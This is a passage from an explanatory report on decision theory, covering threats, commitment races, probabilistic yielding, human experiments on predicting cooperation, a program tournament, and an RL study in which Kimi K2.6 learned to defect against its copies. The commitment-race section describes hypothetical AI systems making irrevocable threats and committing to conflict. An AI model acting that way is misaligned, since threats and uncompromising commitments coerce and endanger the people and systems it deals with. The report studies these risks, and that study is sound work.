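He also pointed out that players can choose what they respond to. A player that yields to threats gives others a reason to make them, so it should respond only to offers it wants others to make. If someone threatens to destroy everything unless paid a ransom, the player should refuse, even if the threat is sincere. If someone proposes a trade that benefits both sides, it should accept.

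Suppose a researcher can release a virus that would cost a trading program and the researcher $150 million each, unless the program pays the researcher $100 million to stop it. The researcher releases the virus only after predicting that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a program that follows causal decision theory pays. But if the researcher's predictions are perfect, the virus is never released against a program with a policy of refusing.

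With imperfect predictions, refusing sometimes leads to the full loss. If the researcher is wrong with probability e, a program that would refuse loses 150e million on average, and one that would pay loses 100(1 − e) million. Refusing is the better policy when e is below 40%.

The rule requires a way to tell threats from offers. On one common definition, a demand is a threat if enforcing it would leave the person who made it worse off than never having made it. A bank's warning that it will repossess a house after missed payments isn't a threat, because repossession recovers the bank's money, and a borrower who ignores the warning will lose the house. By the same test, driving on in Chicken whatever the other player does is a threat, but defecting against a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't, because it gives a higher payoff than cooperating.

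Refusing to yield in Chicken is also a commitment that can hurt the player who makes it, and the aggressor and its target have the same incentive to commit first. Yudkowsky's rule works if the target's refusal comes first, but the players are still competing over who commits first.

Yudkowsky had already identified a related gap in TDT. The theory works when the other player's action depends only on the agent's choice, as the Predictor's does in Newcomb's Problem. But some players respond to how the agent's choice depends on theirs. Such a player might cooperate only with an agent that cooperates if and only if the player does, and defect against one that cooperates regardless. If both players are like this, each has to work out how the other's choice depends on its own, but that depends on how its own choice depends on the other's, and so on without end.

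In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two such players can stop the regress by noticing that their situations are identical and that they will therefore make the same choice. PrudentBot handles much the same problem by searching for proofs. Yudkowsky had no general method for cases with many players, or with players who face different choices, where symmetry gives no answer.

### The commitment race

If being first is an advantage, players will want to commit before they have thought very much. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this could go wrong for players who care only about the consequences of their actions. Kokotajlo calls them bullies and cowards because they threaten anybody they expect to give in, and they give in to any credible threat, no matter how it came about. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control the others.

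Here too, committing "first" means committing before learning about the other player's commitment, not committing earlier in time. Each player gradually learns about the other while making its own choices, and it adapts to the commitments it has learned about so far. Two players can therefore both commit first, like two drivers who each throw out the steering wheel before looking at the other car.

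In Chicken, both drivers can commit to driving on even if each judges the odds sensibly. Suppose each must decide whether to commit before learning anything about the other. A driver who waits will swerve, so the odds are the same as in ordinary Chicken, and committing is better when the chance that the other waits, s, is above one half. Two drivers who each put s at 60% expect 1.8 from committing and 1.6 from waiting, so both commit and get 0.

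If each driver commits half the time, neither can gain by committing more or less often. Each then averages 1.5, and they crash in a quarter of games. Two drivers who waited would get 2 each and never crash.

Good intentions don't necessarily prevent the problem. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two advanced AI systems each think about game theory for a while and then commit to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different standard formulas for a fair division to decide what counts as bullying. One objects to any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution, which makes the product of the players' gains as large as possible. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When the two systems meet years later, they are already committed to a war.

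The formulas can disagree even in simple cases. Suppose two players divide $10, and the second has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives each player $5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first player $6.67 and the second $3.33, so each gets two thirds of the most it could use. If each player insists on the formula that favours it, their demands add up to $11.67.

Kokotajlo argues that intelligent players who see the danger would all benefit from thinking longer, but each still has a reason to commit a little earlier than the rest. To the objection that people rarely carry out devastating threats, he replies that people can't bind themselves at will, whereas an AI system could alter its own code. A friend of his, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he notes that this could have ended very badly if she had been able to commit to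 it. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, and no one has observed one among AI systems.

### Does updatelessness prevent the race?

An updateless player already acts on the commitments it would have wanted to make, but Martín Soto argued in 2024 that this doesn't solve the problem of players racing to commit. An updateless player chooses the policy that looks best from its initial beliefs, and in Chicken it must decide whether that policy should depend on what it learns about the other driver. Letting the policy depend on this avoids crashes, but others can then exploit the player by driving on. Ignoring what it learns prevents this exploitation but leaves the player relying on its first guess. The two drivers who put s at 60% could both be updateless, since each did what looked best from its initial beliefs.

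The player can't solve this by learning everything and then deciding which information to use, because that decision would also depend on what it had learned. The problem can also arise without one player inspecting another, because thinking about the other's incentives can reveal enough to make a player want to yield.

Yudkowsky objected that updateless players don't have to avoid information, because they can learn whatever they like and then react as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that players with different initial beliefs will want different reactions, which may not be compatible. More intelligence may not help. As a Go program improves, it beats humans more easily but not copies of itself, and Soto thinks bargaining between equals is more like playing against a copy.

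One commenter suggested a compromise in which players ignore what they observe but not what they calculate, so they would never have a reason to avoid thinking. But such players would still write 1 in the demand game, and Soto doubted that everyone else would give up the chance to exploit them.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a reply from April 2025, argues that players don't need to hurry. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) A player only has to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, so it can think for as long as it likes, provided it doesn't simulate the other player, and then commit to something moderate. Its author soon became less confident, because a player might imagine its opponent accurately by accident, and put the chance that the solution works at 75%. In the example with two drivers, extra time would help only if it led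 them to better estimates of s or to a less extreme option than driving on.

### Yielding only some of the time

If players can't prevent conflicting commitments, they may be able to make them less harmful. Yudkowsky proposed a rule for a game in which one player offers a division of $10 and the other accepts or rejects it, with both getting nothing after a rejection. If the responder considers $5 each fair, they accept with a probability just below 5/6 when the proposer asks for $6, and just below 5/9 when the proposer asks for $9. The proposer averages just under $5 in both cases, and so gains nothing by asking for more than a fair share, but the responder still accepts most unfair offers.

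In the demand game, a predictor that follows this rule writes 1 about 55% of the time when it foresees a 9, so it averages about $0.55 instead of $1. This leaves a human who understands the rule with no reason to write 9. The equivalent in Chicken is to yield to an aggressor just under two thirds of the time, and so to crash slightly more often than Mennen's threshold of one third.

The rule also reduces the damage when players disagree about fairness. In the example with the two formulas, if the first player demands $6.67 and the second thinks the first deserves $5, the second accepts 75% of the time. If the second player demands $5 and the first thinks the second deserves $3.33, the first accepts two thirds of the time. These players lose a quarter or a third of their possible gains, whereas players who never compromised would lose everything.

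The 2025 reply applies a similar idea to two players who commit blindly to shares of a pie. Each demands 51%, destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, and destroys another half point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each ends up with 47%, so a small overlap in their demands wastes only 6% of the pie. The extra punishment is meant to deter a player from demanding 70% in the hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30%. Without it, a player who demanded too much would lose only the excess, and so would do no worse than if it had demanded less.

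Large overlaps are much worse. If both players demand D percent under the same rule, each ends up with 200 − 3D percent. Demands of 55% leave 35% each, demands of 60% leave 20%, and demands of two thirds leave nothing. The scheme therefore depends on players having roughly similar ideas of a fair share. It also needs something players can divide, whereas a driver in Chicken can only swerve or drive on.

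### Strategic and natural defectors

Some opponents defect because they expect others to yield, and some would defect anyway. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference hardly matters, because defecting is the best reply to both. In Chicken, a player wants to discourage the first kind from defecting but gains nothing by crashing into the second.

A player who can't tell natural defectors from players who have committed to defection yields to both just under two thirds of the time. It therefore averages only about 0.67 against natural defectors, while always yielding to them would earn it 1.

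Even a fairly poor test helps. Suppose the player correctly recognises 90% of natural defectors as natural, but a strategic defector can pass for one with probability g. The table shows how often the player can yield without making strategic defection profitable, and what it then gets from natural defectors:

| Chance of passing for natural (g) | Yields if opponent looks natural | Yields if opponent looks strategic | Payoff against natural defectors |
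|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 67% | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 58% | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 33% | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 83% | 0% | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 74% | 0% | 0.67 |

When half of strategic defectors can pass for natural ones, the player still gets nearly the full point, because it compensates by being firmer with opponents who look strategic. The test becomes useless only when strategic defectors pass as often as natural ones do.

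Strategic players have a strong incentive to disguise themselves better as natural defectors. One method is to send a representative who has no authority to make concessions, as a company does when its customer service staff can't approve refunds. A commenter on the 2025 reply argued that refusing such an opponent punishes whoever decided to create it, even if the opponent itself can no longer decide anything. If most opponents that look natural turn out to have been created this way, players will start refusing all of them and the disguise will stop working. That seems right, but players will then also crash more often with defectors that really are natural.

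The 2025 reply's author found a more serious difficulty and withdrew the original argument because of it. A player could yield only to opponents that committed to defect before they knew it would make this exception. The exception seems harmless because it can't encourage anyone who knows about it, but it lets a player win by committing to defection in ignorance. A player that thinks carefully about its opponents loses this benefit, so the exception again rewards committing early and knowing little.

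The exception may also increase the number of natural defectors, even if nobody becomes one on purpose. Suppose successful policies spread, and everyone else yields to defectors who committed in ignorance. These defectors then spread until they make up half the population, as defectors do among TDT drivers who always swerve. If players instead yield to every defector just under two thirds of the time, defectors get slightly less than 2 from each of these players and 0 from each other. The defectors then do worse than the other players, so they don't spread.

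## What happened when people, programs and language models played?

A conditional cooperator has to tell cooperators from defectors, and experimenters have measured how well people do this in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their results provide values for the error rates in Gauthier's condition.

### How well people predict each other

In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had 99 people talk for half an hour in groups of three strangers. The participants knew that they would then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two people in their group, for $3, $2, $1 or nothing. They also predicted each other's choices. These 198 predictions were more accurate than chance, although anyone who planned to defect had a reason to hide it.

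Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments and combined the results with those of the original experiment and two other replications. Across the six experiments, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the other player cooperated as when the other player defected, with a margin of error from 1.34 to 3.57. Players showed no skill in the experiment with the largest groups.

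If each prediction counts as a decision to accept or reject the other player, this odds ratio depends on the recognition rate, a, and the false acceptance rate, f:

odds ratio = a(1 − f) / (f(1 − a)).

Since a is larger than f, a/f is always smaller than the odds ratio. Gauthier's condition requires a/f to be above 2 even when nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator. With an odds ratio of 2.19, a player could meet it only by accepting fewer than 8% of defectors, and therefore only about 16% of cooperators. The players in these experiments instead predicted cooperation too often. If both kinds of error were equally common, they would be right about 60% of the time, but they would need to be right more than two thirds of the time.

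People's skill therefore seems to be real but too weak to make conditional cooperation worthwhile in the standing Prisoner's Dilemma. It would be enough in Chicken, which these experiments didn't include, unless more than about 96% of drivers were already conditional cooperators.

The estimate could be too low because it leaves out players who said they would defect, whose partners always predicted their choices correctly. The estimate could also be too high for a true one-shot game, because most of the players were students who might meet again on campus, and in one experiment they learned each other's choices afterwards. Without that experiment, the odds ratio falls to 1.99, so a/f can't reach 2 however suspicious a player is.

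### When people have less to go on

People are worse at predicting how others will play if they don't know that a game is coming. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) had 105 students chat in threes for ten minutes before telling them about the game. The students then guessed how the others had played towards them. They were right 109 times out of 206, and chance would have given about 108.

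In 87% of cases, a student's guess about what another person would choose matched their own choice towards that person. This is how conditional cooperators would behave, but the students chose before they guessed, so they may have picked guesses that justified their choices. Orbell and Dawes had likewise concluded that people base their expectations of others on their own tendency to cooperate.

People also struggle to tell from video whether a stranger has cooperated. In *Detecting Defectors When They Have Incentives to Manipulate Their Impressions*, Kiyonari (2010) asked players to record a 30-second message after they had chosen. Their partners watched the recordings without sound. On average, 54.6% of viewers thought that a given cooperator had cooperated, and 49.9% thought that a given defector had. The ratio of these rates is 1.09, and the difference could easily be due to chance. About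 36% of the players had cooperated, so even if all of them were conditional cooperators, the ratio would have to exceed 3.8.

Viewers did slightly better at spotting players who also defected in a second game, in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Most of these players expected their partner in the second game to defect, so Kiyonari suggests the viewers were detecting fear. If so, a conditional cooperator could reject people who would have cooperated if they had felt safe.

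In one pair of experiments, people's judgement was worse than guessing. Myagkov and Orbell, in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, seated 14 players in view of each other and let them choose partners. When players took turns choosing, those who had never cooperated in five earlier games had a 56% chance of being among the first half chosen in one experiment and 62% in the other. More cooperative players had a much lower chance. Myagkov and Orbell conclude that defectors were better at appearing trustworthy than others were at seeing through them, as Binmore's objection to Gauthier would predict. However, only 27 of the 234 players had cooperated in more than two of the five earlier games, so the result depends on few cooperators.

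### What promises add

The players in the 1993 experiment could make promises, which may help explain why they predicted each other better than Manson's students did. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan report the effect of promises in a set of 267 games. Nobody could enforce a promise, because the experimenters hid what the other players had done by paying each player a single sum that combined both games with a random amount. Even so, only about a quarter of players defected when they could make promises, compared with 47% of students outside economics and 72% of economics students when they couldn't.

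Every player promised to cooperate in the conversations that the researchers recorded, so a promise did not identify who would keep it. Promises still seem to have made people more cooperative, and they may be more informative when fewer people make them. In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven studied a Prisoner's Dilemma on a television show, where observers correctly expected more frequent cooperation from players who volunteered a promise.

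Frank and colleagues also asked students what they would do if they were certain of their partner's choice. Of 41 students outside economics, 27 said they would cooperate with a sure cooperator and 36 said they would defect against a sure defector. Between 22 and 27 of them must have given both answers, so 54% to 66% of the group described themselves as conditional cooperators. With that many, a/f must exceed a threshold between 2.5 and 2.9. Among 31 economics students, only 12 or 13 gave both answers, which raises the threshold to about 3.5. These were questionnaire answers, and people may act differently when money is at stake.

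The experiments suggest that many people want to cooperate conditionally but can't recognise each other well enough to benefit from it. They don't show that those people should commit to defection instead. The players earned a few dollars from strangers, whereas people usually choose whom to trust among those they know and have much better evidence about.

### Cooperating with someone similar

Ilan Fischer, of the University of Haifa, studied players who rely on how similar their opponent seems. Suppose a player believes that the opponent will make the same choice with probability p, whatever that choice is. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff if

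p > (T − S)/(T − S + R − P).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the accuracy p must exceed 75%, the level at which a player who faces only responsive opponents breaks even.

Fischer tested the rule on 215 undergraduates by varying both the payoffs and how similar the opponent appeared to be. The table gives the share who cooperated:

| Similarity needed for cooperation to pay | Opponent seems dissimilar | Opponent seems similar |
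|---|---|---|
| 63% | 33% | 59% |
| 80% | 25% | 34% |

Students cooperated more with opponents who seemed similar, and more when the payoffs required less similarity, as the rule predicts. But the rule is reliable only if p is accurate. Two students from the most cooperative group, each cooperating 59% of the time and choosing independently, would make the same choice only 52% of the time, well short of 63%. An opponent who seems similar may not be responsive, and a defector could exploit a player who confuses similarity with responsiveness.

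### A tournament for programs

Programs can read each other much more thoroughly than people can. In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong entered programs in a tournament of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas for a prize of half a bitcoin. Each program played every other program once, and in each game it received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose a move.

The rules put conditional cooperators at a disadvantage. A program that ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, but its opponent was scored as if it had faced a defector. Under the standing payoffs, two programs that simulated each other until time ran out would each get 0, whereas two DefectBots would each get 1. The rules also barred entrants from copying each other's code, and no program played against itself, so a CliqueBot would never have met a copy of itself and would have done no better than DefectBot.

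The three highest-scoring of the 21 entries all ignored their opponent's code and chose at random, and the winner was more likely to defect than to cooperate. Such a program never runs out of time, and it can exploit an opponent that simulates it once and copies the result. A program that cooperates 40% of the time averages 1.4 against such an opponent, while DefectBot gets 1. Against opponents whose actions don't depend on its own, the random program averages 0.4 less than DefectBot.

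One entrant also misled the others before the tournament by announcing that his program would cooperate only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, and inviting people to plan accordingly. The program he submitted did the reverse, defecting against exactly those programs. Anyone who had made their own program more cooperative toward CooperateBot in response would have done worse. His announcement did not commit him, because only the submitted code determined what his program did.

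A tournament is also a poor guide to which policy earns most, because entrants want to beat each other. One participant pointed out that a defector rises in the rankings when its opponent fails to answer, even though the defector's payoff is the same as if the opponent had defected. The entrants played only one tournament, so they couldn't replace programs that did badly. Conditional cooperators did much better in the simulated populations of Duclaux and colleagues, where successful programs spread.

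### Training a language model against its own copies

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes how this training changed Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers wrote 32 versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the opponent is a copy of the model reading the same prompt. In one version, two market stallholders each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. The payoffs are 2, 1, 0 and −1, each one point lower than this report's usual payoffs.

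Two copies of the model cooperate with the same probability, though their answers can differ because the output is partly random. If that probability is x, each copy averages x points, so always cooperating scores highest. Before training, Kimi often reasoned this way. In the example with the stalls, it first identified slashing the price as the dominant action, then concluded that its copy would make the same choice it did, and held the price.

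The training nevertheless favoured defection. For each prompt, the researchers collected 16 answers, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. In any group with both kinds of answer, a defector scores 17/15 of a point more than a cooperator, because it keeps the point that a cooperator loses and faces one more cooperator among the other 15. The scoring treats the other answers as fixed, as a causal decision theorist would, so it rewards defection even though a model that always defects earns 0 against its copy and one that always cooperates earns 1.

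Kimi's opinions changed along with its play. After 70 rounds of training, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is the correct theory. When the researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, Kimi said yes 18 times out of 20. It had never said so before training.

The researchers also used 130 questions that compare causal decision theory with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. An agent that follows evidential decision theory cooperates with a copy of itself because cooperating is evidence that the copy will too. After training, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with the evidential theory to agreeing only with the causal one, and two switched the other way.

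Kimi's new view depended on how the question was worded. Kimi never agreed that the forum LessWrong, whose members mostly favour cooperating with a copy, recommends irrational behaviour in this dilemma. When the question mentioned LessWrong, Kimi's reasoning tended to return to the conclusion that cooperation is rational.

Kimi learned to defect even though the prompts told it exactly whom it was facing, so this is a different problem from failing to recognise a cooperator. Training against copies had made Oesterheld and colleagues' much smaller networks more cooperative. But in that training, a change to a network also changed its opponent, whereas Kimi's answers were each scored by comparison with others that were already fixed.

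Kimi chose single actions and never had to commit to a policy that an opponent could read, so the experiment doesn't compare unconditional defection with conditional cooperation. The researchers designed it to produce the effect with as few resources as possible, and they think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on dilemmas this direct. More general training with several agents might push a model the same way, though the effect would probably be weaker and noisier. Developers might also easily override it by training the model to reason as they want.
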